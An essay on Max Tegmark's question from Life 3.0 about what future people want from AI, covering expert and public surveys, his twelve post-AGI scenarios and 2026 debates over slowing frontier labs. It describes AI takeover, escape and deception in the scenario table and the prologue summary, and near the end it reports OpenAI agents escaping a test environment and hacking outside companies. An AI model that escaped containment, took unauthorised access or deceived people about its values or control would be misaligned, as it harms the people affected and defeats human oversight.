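# Max Tegmark's question about AI: what future do we want?

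## The argument in Life 3.0 and the quarrel it was meant to replace

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who worked mainly on cosmology before he turned to artificial intelligence. In August 2017 he published *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a popular book about what may become of life if people build machines that outdo them at everything. Halfway through the book, he urges readers to ask what future they want before such machines exist. He tells them they have probably been asking the wrong question, which is what AI will do to the future.

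Tegmark already had an organisation working along these lines, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies towards good outcomes. He founded it in the spring of 2014 with Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, one of the people behind Skype. In January 2015 FLI brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and entrepreneurs to a beach resort in Puerto Rico for a conference that the organisers deliberately gave an unalarming title, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". In the book's epilogue, Tegmark describes the aim of the conference as a shift "from worrying to working". Almost everyone there signed an open letter proposing that the field aim at beneficial intelligence rather than intelligence of any kind, and more than eight thousand people eventually added their names. Elon Musk pledged $10 million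 for safety research, and FLI funded thirty-seven of the roughly three hundred teams that applied for a share of it.

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, good or bad. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. A superintelligent machine could have goals that are no use to anybody, so Tegmark is also concerned with alignment, which means making an AI's goals match the goals people want it to have. His example is an engineer who has no ill will towards ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. The book's title refers to three stages of life. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution fixes both their bodies and their behaviour. Humans are Life 2.0, because they can learn. Life 3.0 could redesign its body as well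 as its mind.

### The camps

In chapter 1, Tegmark sorts the debate by two questions: when, if ever, AI will pass the human level, and whether that will be good for humanity.

The people Tegmark calls digital utopians expect it to happen this century and to turn out well almost by itself. His chief example is Google co-founder Larry Page, whom he heard arguing with Musk late into the night at a party in Napa Valley in 2015. Page argued that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that people should let digital minds go free. Musk kept asking why such minds would spare the things humans care about, and Page accused him of being "specieist".

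Like Page, techno-skeptics don't worry about superhuman AI, but because they think it is so hard to build that it is centuries away. Andrew Ng, formerly chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100% sure that superhuman AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, and declined to lower the figure when Tegmark suggested 99%.

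Tegmark's own camp is the beneficial-AI movement. Its members think the outcome could be very good or very bad, depending on the work people do beforehand. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told Tegmark in a Paris café in 2014 that the questions were so hard that researchers should start right away to have the answers when they need them.

Tegmark's diagram of the debate includes a fourth group, the Luddites, who expect a bad outcome and oppose AI. He names no advocate for them and gives them no section of their own.

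Tegmark's map of the debate therefore slightly favors the beneficial-AI movement. Someone who declines, on his grounds, to choose between optimism and pessimism still believes that the outcome is open and that effort can shift it. The beneficial-AI movement shares this belief. Page rejects it because he expects a good outcome, and the Luddites reject it because they expect a bad one. Tegmark is thus taking a side in the quarrel, though this is no objection to his argument.

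### How much of the quarrel is real

Tegmark dislikes much of the arguing between the camps. In chapter 1 he separates the real controversies, where leading experts disagree, from "boring pseudo-controversies" in which people talk past each other. Some of these are about words, since two people who mean different things by "consciousness" can argue indefinitely. Others arise when people attribute beliefs to the opposing camp that hardly anyone in it holds. By his account, people who worry about AI fear a competent machine with the wrong goals, rather than robots becoming conscious or evil. In 2017 most of them thought such a machine was still decades away.

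Tegmark lays much of the blame on the press. Fear sells, and a reader who knows only Ng's line about Mars will conclude that Ng doesn't care about safety. Tegmark reports that Ng does care, but puts near-term problems first because his timeline is longer. At an MIT event in 2014, Musk talked for an hour about space, then answered one question about AI with a phrase about "summoning the demon", and most outlets reported only that answer. FLI kept journalists out of the Puerto Rico conference to avoid such coverage. These are good anecdotes, but they don't show how much of the disagreement the press caused. Tegmark may also have had a reason to blame the press, since he was then trying to persuade AI researchers to meet with Musk.

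The boldest version of the claim is the headline of a 2017 interview with Tegmark on Motherboard, Vice's technology site, *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence Is Not Real*. The interviewer reasons that the people most worried about AI also expect wonderful things from it if it goes right. Tegmark himself was more careful. He called the argument over whether things will go well or badly a "quibble" and said he would rather discuss what to do. He also saw a practical use in talking about hope, because he thought people who look only at the downsides "get paralyzed by fear" and society fractures, while excitement about a wonderful future can get people to collaborate. He gave no evidence for this psychological claim in the interview. He also accepted that the camps exist. In August 2017 he had already said on FLI's podcast that leading researchers "totally disagree"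 about both when and what, as Davey's *Transcript* (2017) records.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, offers a way to check whether researchers really divide into the hopeful and the fearful. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents were asked to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the latter.

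In the survey reported in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of all respondents, 64% put some probability on both extremes. The researchers concluded that a single axis from optimism to pessimism is too simple to describe these views.

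This is good evidence against dividing researchers into lovers and haters, but weaker evidence that there are no camps, because 5% is a low threshold. A researcher who gives extinction 5% and a good outcome 90% meets it, but she would still disagree about a lot with a colleague who reverses the numbers. About half of the net optimists gave a figure below 5%.

Grace and colleagues also asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Most of the researchers surveyed therefore agree with Tegmark that misunderstanding is common, but they seem to find it among the worried, while he finds a good deal of it among those who dismiss the worry. Yet 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. FLI went to Puerto Rico to look for this kind of agreement, which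 doesn't seem to require agreement about how likely the risks are.

There is also evidence that experts do fall into camps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that their beliefs cluster ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Experts who see AI as a controllable tool also tend to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks, that AI systems will have no goals of their own, and that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. They also know less about alignment research. Experts who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives for self-preservation, and they favour precaution. The camps differ more over what sort of thing AI is than over whether they like it. Ignorance of the literature may explain some of the gap. But two people who understood each other perfectly could still disagree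 about whether the off switch will work, which makes this a real controversy by Tegmark's own standard.

### The passage that closes chapter 4

Tegmark introduces his question at the end of chapter 4, in a section headed "What Will Actually Happen?" He admits that nobody has any idea what will happen if people succeed in building AGI. He asks whether anyone will build it, whether it will then improve itself within days or over decades, and who or what will control it, and with what goals. About half of the AI experts at the Puerto Rico conference guessed that AGI would be built by 2055, and at a follow-up conference two years later the date had moved to 2047. He reports that serious thinkers disagree widely about the outcome, from those who expect doom by default to those who think a splendid outcome is virtually guaranteed.

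Tegmark then criticizes his own heading for asking what will happen. He calls this "a trick question" because it treats the outcome as already settled.

He explains this with aliens. Suppose that a civilisation with far better technology than ours were to arrive tomorrow. It would be reasonable to ask what was going to happen as the spaceships approached, since people would probably have no influence over it. Now suppose that the superior civilisation consists of machines that people built. People then had a great deal of influence, which they used when they created the AI, so they should ask instead: "What should happen? What future do we want?" They can begin to steer only after thinking hard about that, and he ends the section by saying that "if we don't know what we want, we're unlikely to get it."

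Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It makes sense to ask only what will happen when the people asking cannot affect the outcome.
2. People can affect the outcome of advanced AI, because it will exist only if they build it.
3. What people want affects how they use that influence.
4. People who don't know what they want are unlikely to get it.
5. Therefore people should work out what future they want, and should do so before they build the AI.

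On the first page of chapter 5, Tegmark supplies the step from having wants to having influence when he writes that "what we want will affect the outcome". The conclusion includes the word "before" because his tenses place that influence at the time when people created the machine. Once the machine is far more capable than they are, people may be in much the same position as those watching the spaceships.

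Tegmark's argument does not depend on forecasts of AI being poor, though they are unsteady. Grace and colleagues found that the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Even if the forecasts were excellent, people who knew where AI was heading would still have a reason to steer it.

Forecasting is still useful under this argument, because the driver also needs to know what will happen if she turns left. Chapter 4 contains many conditional forecasts of this kind. Tegmark thinks, for instance, that a rapid rise to superintelligence would probably leave a single power in charge of the world, while a slow one would be more likely to leave many competing powers. He objects to unconditional forecasts, which people make as though they were spectators.

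The step I would expect a sceptical reader to stop at is the one about influence, and in particular the word "people".

Nobody on Earth has any say in the alien story, whereas humanity as a whole has a great deal in the AI story. Yet in chapter 1 Tegmark guesses that if superintelligent digital life takes over the universe in his lifetime, it will be because of Larry Page's decisions. If he is right, the influence belongs to Page, and nearly everyone else would have as little say over the machines as over the alien spaceships, unless they found a way to make their wishes count with the people building the machines.

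The closing line has circulated in several versions, most of which began with Tegmark himself. In chapter 1 he asks, "What sort of future do you want?" Two days after the book came out, he warned on the radio, in Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), that "if you have no clue what sort of future you're trying to create", you are "very unlikely to get it". The broadcaster PRI used that version in an article based on the interview. On the FLI podcast the question became "What kind of future do we want to aim for?", and the consequence of having no answer was that "we're not going to get it". The book's version is the best because it makes a plausible claim about odds. The podcast version is too strong, since people do sometimes get a future they like by accident.

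### The student and the sunrise

Tegmark often backs up the warning with a story about career advice. In the epilogue, an MIT student comes to his office and he asks where she sees herself in a decade. If she replied that she might be in a cancer ward, or in a cemetery after an accident with a bus, he would give her a hard time. The details change to ten years and a truck on Science Friday, and to twenty years and a tractor in the podcast that Davey transcribed. In every version, he wants her to say with some enthusiasm where she hopes to be before they discuss the pitfalls. He thinks society plans about as badly as the student does, because nearly all its films and novels about the future are dystopias.

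Unlike the example of the aliens, the story shows why a list of fears is not enough to plan with, since one can avoid most accidents by staying in bed. But the joke depends on the disasters being unlikely. A student who had just found a lump would be right to bring up the cancer ward first. The student is also planning only her own life, whereas humanity includes several billion people who want different things.

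Tegmark has a partial reply to this last point, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argues that positive visions underlie much cooperation, from marriages and company mergers to the decision of independent states to form the USA. Nobody gives up something they have without imagining a greater gain. This explains how a shared vision would help people cooperate, but doesn't show that they would come to share one. Tegmark acknowledged this on the podcast, where he said there was obviously no consensus about which values machines should safeguard, and asked whether the goals should be Donald Trump's, Hillary Clinton's or those of ISIS.

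Brynjolfsson also gave Tegmark the term "mindful optimism" for his outlook. It means expecting good things to happen if people plan carefully and work hard for them, unlike the confidence that the sun will rise tomorrow whatever anybody does. This is how Tegmark can call himself an optimist while holding that machines smarter than humans will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. His optimism is conditional on people doing that planning and work, and leaves open how likely they are to do it.

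### Will, should and can

In 2017 Tegmark tended to mix three questions: what will happen, what should happen, and what people can do today. In chapter 4 he replaces the forecast with the question of what people want, but in interviews he more often replaced it with the question of what they can do. On Science Friday he set aside both the quibble about worrying and the urge to "speculate about exactly what's going to happen", and asked what concrete things would make the outcome as good as possible. He said much the same to Vice and, when asked for examples, gave three: fund safety research, negotiate a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, and make sure that the wealth from automation leaves everybody better off. He did not include halting technology, which he called unrealistic and "a suicide recipe". That view is relevant to his later campaigns.

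People can agree on steps like these without agreeing on a destination. Someone who wants digital minds to fill the galaxy and someone who wants nobody ever to build one can both want computers that don't crash. FLI handed out its research grants two years before the book appeared, without first settling what the future should look like. At least some steering can therefore start before people have thought hard about the future they want, which seems to conflict with Tegmark's claim that the thinking must come first.

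But the practical question does depend on forecasts. Tegmark likes to compare safety research to home insurance, which people buy even though the chance of a fire is below 1%. The comparison should persuade anyone who thinks the risk is small but real, though not Brooks, who is 100% certain of his forecast.

Experts mostly argue about forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down debates between opposing experts into premises and conclusions to find where they disagreed. In the debate on existential risk, which included the AI scientist Yann LeCun, they disagreed about how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. In the debate on economic risk, they disagreed about whether the labour market will adjust on its own. Both disagreements were over causes and predictions, not over which consequences are desirable. The third debate, which covered whether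 conversational AI can relieve loneliness among other subjects, was the only one in which forecasts were not an outsized source of disagreement.

If those debates are typical, asking what should happen does little to settle the central dispute. LeCun and his opponents already agree that they want AI to stay under control. Asking what should happen can also divide people. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower pace, 39% a faster one and 27% the current speed. Some of that split presumably also reflects different forecasts.

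Tegmark's question is most useful when better forecasts would not settle a disagreement. When Page and Musk argued by the pool in Napa, they disagreed partly about facts, since Musk doubted that digital minds would leave alone what humans care about. But Page's charge that Musk was "specieist" was about values. Even if they had agreed on every prediction, Page could still have welcomed a universe that belonged to machines, and Musk could still have objected to it. Tegmark wrote chapter 5's twelve sketches of the world after AGI, and asked readers which they preferred, to bring out differences of this sort.

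## The twelve scenarios and the 2017 online survey

Chapter 5 has the title "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years" and opens with seven questions. Tegmark suggests that readers jot down tentative answers, read the chapter, and then see whether they have changed their minds. He puts each question in terms of what the reader wants, and they come to this:

1. Should there be superintelligence?
2. Should humans go on existing, give way to machines, or turn themselves into cyborgs or uploads (minds that run on computers)?
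3. Should humans or machines be in control?
4. Should AIs be conscious?
5. Should the aim be to maximise positive experiences or to minimise suffering, or should this sort itself out?
6. Should life spread into the cosmos?
7. Should civilisation strive for a purpose the reader sympathises with, or is it enough that future life forms seem content, even if their goals look banal?

None of these questions requires a forecast, and a reader could answer them all in a couple of minutes, but some of the answers conflict. Someone who wants superintelligence and also wants humans in control is in effect asking for a very clever servant. If they also want it to be conscious (question 4), they are asking for a slave, since the servant cannot leave. The rest of the chapter is effective at making readers confront such conflicts.

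### The scenarios

Tegmark chose his twelve "aftermath scenarios" to span the range from high technology to none, and he doesn't claim that the list is complete. At the end of the chapter he sorts them into those where superintelligence coexists with humans, those where something prevents superintelligence, and those where humans die out and either AIs or nothing takes their place. Conn (2017) summarized each scenario for FLI's website in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*.

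| Outcome | Scenario | What the world is like | A drawback Tegmark gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence coexists with humans | Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace thanks to property rights | Property is the only rule, so nothing prevents squalor or even torture |
| | Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Life is pleasant but can feel meaningless |
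| | Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier and leaves them feeling in control | It lets some preventable suffering happen in order to stay hidden |
| | Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it invents | Much depends on who controls it, and it may escape |
| | Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Human happiness is not what the zoo is for |
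| Something prevents superintelligence | Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live without property, on a guaranteed income | Superintelligence may come along after all |
| | Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only to stop anyone building another | Technology stalls for good |
| | 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans some AI research | Nobody can change the rules |
| | Reversion | Humanity goes back to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish | People have no defence against the next big asteroid |
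| Humans die out | Conquerors | AI gets rid of humans by a method they don't understand | Its goal might be as banal as making paper clips |
| | Descendants | AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy children | The AIs may only be pretending to share human values |
| | Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out before anyone builds superintelligence | It could happen by accident, though almost nobody wants it |

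Two of Tegmark's classifications are odd. He counts the zookeeper as "friendly AI", although it keeps people for much the same reason that people keep pandas in zoos. He also lists the gatekeeper as a way to prevent superintelligence, but it is itself a superintelligence and only prevents a second one.

In the chapter's first six scenarios, each is a response to the one before. The libertarian utopia allows a lot of suffering, so Tegmark introduces a dictator that abolishes suffering. The dictator leaves people with no real challenges, so Tegmark turns to a world without superintelligence, in which humans run their own affairs.

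That world is the egalitarian utopia, which Tegmark takes from *Manna*, a 2003 novel by Marshall Brain. Brain starts from open-source software, which anyone may copy for free, and extends the idea to physical goods. A house or a car is an arrangement of atoms, which are plentiful. Robots build whatever a person asks for from free designs, then take it apart and reuse the material when the person tires of it. They also build the renewable power plants, so energy is practically free. Everyone receives a monthly income from the government to spend on goods and rent, which stops hoarders from claiming so much that others go short. Brain expects more invention under this system because people would no longer have to earn a living, and Tegmark adds that Einstein didn't come up with relativity for the money.

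Tegmark has two objections. The robots that do nearly all the work seem fairly intelligent, yet people in the novel assume that the robots have no consciousness and need no rights. He compares this with the American South, where white people were better off because slaves did much of their work. He also doubts that the arrangement would last. In the novel, people have neural implants that connect them to a network called Vertebrane, and a large group known as Vites live almost entirely in virtual reality while the system feeds and washes their bodies. A natural next step for the Vites would be to upload themselves and do without brains, and it is unclear what would then stop one of these minds from growing into a superintelligence. Tegmark doesn't list among the drawbacks that Vertebrane can disable the muscles of anyone who seems about to commit a crime, though many readers would.

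If the utopia is unstable, a person who chooses it may be choosing a pleasant interval followed by one of the other eleven scenarios. Even to decide whether she wants it, she needs some forecast of what it would lead to.

Tegmark's remedy for the instability is the gatekeeper, an AI that would prevent rival superintelligences from appearing but would not stop people from driving themselves extinct. So he has the AI look after people as well, and calls the result the protector god. In the 1930s, such an AI might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It must let some disasters happen to avoid being noticed, much as the codebreakers at Bletchley Park acted on only some of their warnings of German submarine attacks. The protector god also complicates question 3, because many people in this world would wrongly say that humans were in control.

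Tegmark tried the scenarios out on friends and colleagues and found "no consensus whatsoever". People who liked a scenario tended to be bothered by something in it, and he concludes that all twelve "involve objectionable elements". This is not very surprising, since he spends so much of the chapter on drawbacks. He takes these reactions as a reason for many more people to join the discussion. They also suggest that the future a person wants may depend mainly on which drawbacks that person would accept.

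### The survey

The book directs readers to a companion website, Age of AI, to record their answers and compare them with other people's. FLI posted the results on its own site, where Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, presented the answers of the first 14,866 participants and argued that a future meant to benefit as many people as possible needs as many voices as possible. Kumar (2017) made the same appeal to FLI's subscribers in *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*.

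The survey mostly followed the book. The results begin with when, if ever, AI will outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, a kind of forecast that Tegmark had called a trick question, and whether that will be a good thing. They then cover whether people want superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrives, what a future civilisation should strive for, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of the twelve scenarios people prefer. The book's question about consciousness concerns AIs in general, but the survey asked more narrowly whether respondents would want their own "AI helper" to be conscious. Someone might welcome conscious machines in general and still prefer a helper that isn't conscious.

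FLI published the results as charts. Tegmark summarized an opinion poll with matching questions in a 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* (Amara transcript). He was struck that "most people actually want us to build superintelligence". Respondents agreed most on helping life spread into the cosmos and much less on who or what should be in charge, and he was amused that some wanted only machines in charge. There was "total disagreement" about the role of humans.

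If the claim about "most people" comes from the 2017 survey, it means most of those who answered. The survey was opt-in and open to anyone, and the people most likely to come across it were Tegmark's readers and FLI's followers. The large number of answers doesn't correct for this, because more answers would only have given a more precise picture of the sort of person who answers. For instance, respondents may have been enthusiastic about settling the cosmos partly because Tegmark is a cosmologist who devoted the next chapter of his book to the subject.

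A survey like this can still show that a view exists. Some people do want machines in sole charge, for example. The survey's most useful result is probably that people interested enough in Tegmark's question to answer it disagree about the answer. The general public may not be as divided. People who have never thought about uploading their minds might nearly all be against it.

The fixed list of scenarios also creates problems. FLI's page referred people to Conn's cheat sheet, with chapter 5 as the more detailed alternative, but the cheat sheet leaves out most of the drawbacks. Its descriptions, which repeat the book's, are far from neutral. Conn writes that most people in the benevolent dictator scenario approve of it, and she calls the state that bans AI research "Orwellian". The list also had no option for respondents who wanted governments to forbid superintelligence and otherwise leave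 life much as it is. They could instead choose a surveillance state, an Amish-style society, a world without property, or a superintelligent gatekeeper. Tegmark left their preferred option out because he thought at the time that only a global totalitarian state could enforce a broad renunciation of technology.

Counting favourites can also mislead. At the end of chapter 4, Tegmark says he is curious how readers would rank the outcomes from best to worst, but a count of favourites records only their first choices. Suppose 60% of respondents want a friendly superintelligence and split evenly between the libertarian utopia, the benevolent dictator and the protector god. Each gets 20%, so a scenario that 25% choose and everyone else detests comes first.

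### Polls of the American public

A 2018 survey of a nationally representative sample of American adults gave a rather different picture. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe conducted it for GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford University. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter of their report on this subject (GovAI, 2019), 31% supported developing it, 27% opposed it, 29% leaned neither way and 12% didn't know. Men, people on high incomes and people with experience of technology were more supportive, but supporters were a minority in every group.

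GovAI's *Appendix B* gives the sample as 2,000 people and prints the questionnaire, which asked "How much do you support or oppose" the development of such machines. It also asked what long-run impact respondents expected the machines to have on humanity. About 27% thought it would be good and 34% bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction".

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Tegmark's "most people", and the difference in definitions probably makes this harder. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were less supportive of high-level machine intelligence than of AI in general, so they would probably support superintelligence even less. But Zhang and Dafoe called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive", and nearly everyone they surveyed would have been new to the subject.

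*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the Future of Life Institute's national poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October. FLI first gave respondents short descriptions of terms such as "superhuman AI", whereas *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports on a survey in which US adults estimated when superintelligence would emerge and decided for themselves what the word meant. In FLI's poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, and 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development of AI. FLI described the poll as the first large public survey, to its knowledge, on attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence, though Zhang and Dafoe had asked Americans about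 something very close to AGI seven years earlier.

FLI also campaigns on the issue. Three days after posting the poll, it released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, as AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported. The headline of FLI's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, ends with the words "Poll Shows Americans Don't Want It". This overstates the result, because the 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. In FLI's separate figures for "expert-level" AI, 17% said never and 40% said not until it is proven safe and controllable.

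Independent polls from earlier in 2025 that FLI cites also found more worry than hope, though their questions were about AI in general. In April, Quinnipiac University found that 44% of US adults expected AI to do more harm than good, while 38% expected the opposite. In March, YouGov found that 37% of respondents were concerned that AI could end the human race.

FLI's 2017 and 2025 surveys can't show that opinion reversed, though comparing Tegmark's 2018 remark with FLI's 2025 headline might suggest it. Opinion may have changed, but FLI asked different people different questions. In 2017 it asked about the end result, whether people wanted superintelligence to exist. In 2025 it asked on what terms anyone should build it. A reader of *Life 3.0* who wanted superintelligence in 2017, provided that its goals matched hers, could have joined the 64% in 2025 without changing her mind.

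## How others have used and criticised the question

Reviewers mostly liked *Life 3.0* when it came out, but they were slow to say what future they wanted. Some went back to the question Tegmark had asked them to drop. Dan Falk, in Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, described the book's subject as "where AI is taking us and whether we should be worried". Falk's wording suggests that people are carried along by AI, while Tegmark wanted his readers to think of themselves as steering it.

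Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, a review for The Wall Street Journal, noticed the change of question. He thought it "quite noble, if a tad naive", and lost patience when he found the companion website full of promotional material for the book. His more serious complaint was that Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of his scenarios, which "makes the whole exercise seem divorced from reality". Tegmark could reply that he held back so that readers would make up their own minds. This is a fair answer about values, since readers can judge whether they would like to live under a protector god. But they can't judge whether anyone could build one, and preferring an impossible future doesn't help them decide what to do.

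The science writer Brian Clegg (2017) called the long list of scenarios in *Life 3.0* "dull reading" and compared futurology to hearing about someone else's dream. Tegmark would presumably agree that other people's futures are less engaging, since he wanted readers to come up with their own. Still, Clegg's boredom is a bad sign for a chapter meant to start a worldwide conversation.

Tegmark told Vice that he had wanted to write an optimistic book, but reviewers disagreed about whether he had. Rose thought most of it was about how things could go wrong. Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, thought it made a persuasive case that AI could reduce humanity to fighting with sticks and stones unless people act with extreme care. The historian Yuval Noah Harari's review in The Guardian ran under the headline "we are ignoring the AI apocalypse". But Anthony, in *Smarter than us*,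 an interview for The Observer, called the book "much more a celebration" of what superintelligence could do. Tegmark had offered his question as a way out of the quarrel between optimists and pessimists, but reviewers still placed him on one side or the other. Stuart Russell, who already sided with Tegmark, wrote in Nature that he was unlikely to disagree strongly with the book's premise.

### Later uses

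Other writers have repeated Tegmark's scenarios more widely than his question. Math Scholar's *The future of artificial intelligence* retells the scenarios as possible paths for society. It first summarises the book's prologue, in which a computer called Prometheus takes over the world within a few years, and warns readers who find that story far-fetched, "Don't count on it." SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a commercial study guide, follows Tegmark more closely, introducing chapter 5 as a discussion of the kind of future humans want and why.

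Globaia's *How It Could Go* is a much larger map, with 26 ways for humans and AI to coexist and eight routes to an AI takeover. It shares the label "egalitarian utopia" with Tegmark's list. Globaia places each future by how much control humans keep and how well they fare, and observes that most of the futures involve giving up control. The two axes improve on a plain list because they separate control from welfare, which Tegmark's readers had to weigh together. A person under a benevolent dictator, for example, can fare very well and control nothing. But Globaia presents the map as a guide to "where the AI story might end", so it too turns a set of choices back into a forecast. The number of futures of each kind on the map is also little guide to how likely that kind is, since it depends on which futures Globaia thought of.

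The closest argument to Tegmark's in recent policy writing comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls people who imagined that building AI was like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks they were wrong, because the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Amodei uses the dice as Tegmark uses the approaching aliens, to illustrate the mistake of treating the outcome as beyond our control.

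Amodei, however, uses the idea to help answer whether he should work on AI at all. If the risk were fixed and high, a decent person would stay away, but if it depends on the builder's care, a careful person has a reason to build. Tegmark's premise that people can affect the outcome therefore doesn't favour caution by itself, and can equally encourage somebody to found an AI company.

### Who decides

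Anthony responded to what Tegmark had written about Larry Page's influence. Anthony wrote that Page may be thoughtful, but that as a businessman he cares mainly about profit and beating his competitors, and that too much of the power to decide lies with "unrepresentative tech billionaires".

Others have made the same complaint about the field as a whole. In their 2021 paper *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform humans in one field after another, tends to concentrate decisions in an "engineering elite". They prefer systems that add to human creativity and cooperation. Nearly all of Tegmark's scenarios either include autonomous systems or describe a world that has prevented them, so a reader who shares this preference would have trouble finding it on his list.

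The question of who decides came up again in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse and, in effect, agreed with Tegmark that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He concluded that Amodei should have less power. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf saw no reason to let the industry police itself.

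Tegmark had seen the difficulty in 2017, when he told Vice that the choice of goals for AI should not be left to "computer geeks like myself" and that philosophers, ethicists and everybody else needed to join the conversation. But joining it would not give them a vote, and he didn't explain how the discussion would reach the people building AI.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has a more practical answer. In an interview published by SayIt (2025), Tang describes methods for combining the public's preferences into "good-enough group selfies", rough pictures of what people think, which they can use to steer policy. Taiwan used these methods on deepfake regulation. On this view, a government can do a good deal to create a "we", even though there may not be one at the outset.

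This is the best reply to the objection, though deepfakes are a fairly easy case. Most people dislike being impersonated, and Taiwan's government could act on the result. No government can act for humanity on whether machines should replace it, and on that question Tang's process would show Page and Musk holding opposite views. Tang's methods are more likely to help with the rules for the next few years than with the choice among twelve futures.

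### Getting what one wants

People can also agree on what they want and still not get it. Tegmark concedes this in chapter 5, noting that almost nobody wants a nuclear war but one may happen anyway. With AI the trouble is competition. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat.

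Suppose that two labs each choose between racing and slowing, and that both would rather slow together than race together. Each still does better by racing whatever the other does, because it takes the lead if the other slows and avoids being left behind if the other races. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had slowed together. Clearer ideas about the future would not help them as long as each has to choose alone.

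Employees of the leading AI companies said much the same about themselves in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement they published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories did not specify when development should be slowed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were for slowing it if that ever became necessary.

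The signatories were also a small minority of their colleagues. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 10% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI, and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, or 4% overall. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). These figures date from the day of publication, and some of the other 96% had probably not heard of the letter. Senior people signed at a higher rate, which matters more if a few people make the decisions.

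David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, did not accept that the labs were unable to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that, after Amodei's September essay, Sacks told the two companies to slow down themselves and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, rather than government approval of models, to discipline the companies. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

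Sacks has a point about the trap. OpenAI paused some of its own training that summer, after its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. In November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay at Anthropic. A lab can therefore slow down without waiting for its rivals, at least for a while. But it bears all the losses from the delay while everybody shares the benefit, so such pauses are likely to be short. Liability would make carelessness more expensive, which helps with harms that a company can afford to pay for, but it does much less about a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, or about competitors in China.

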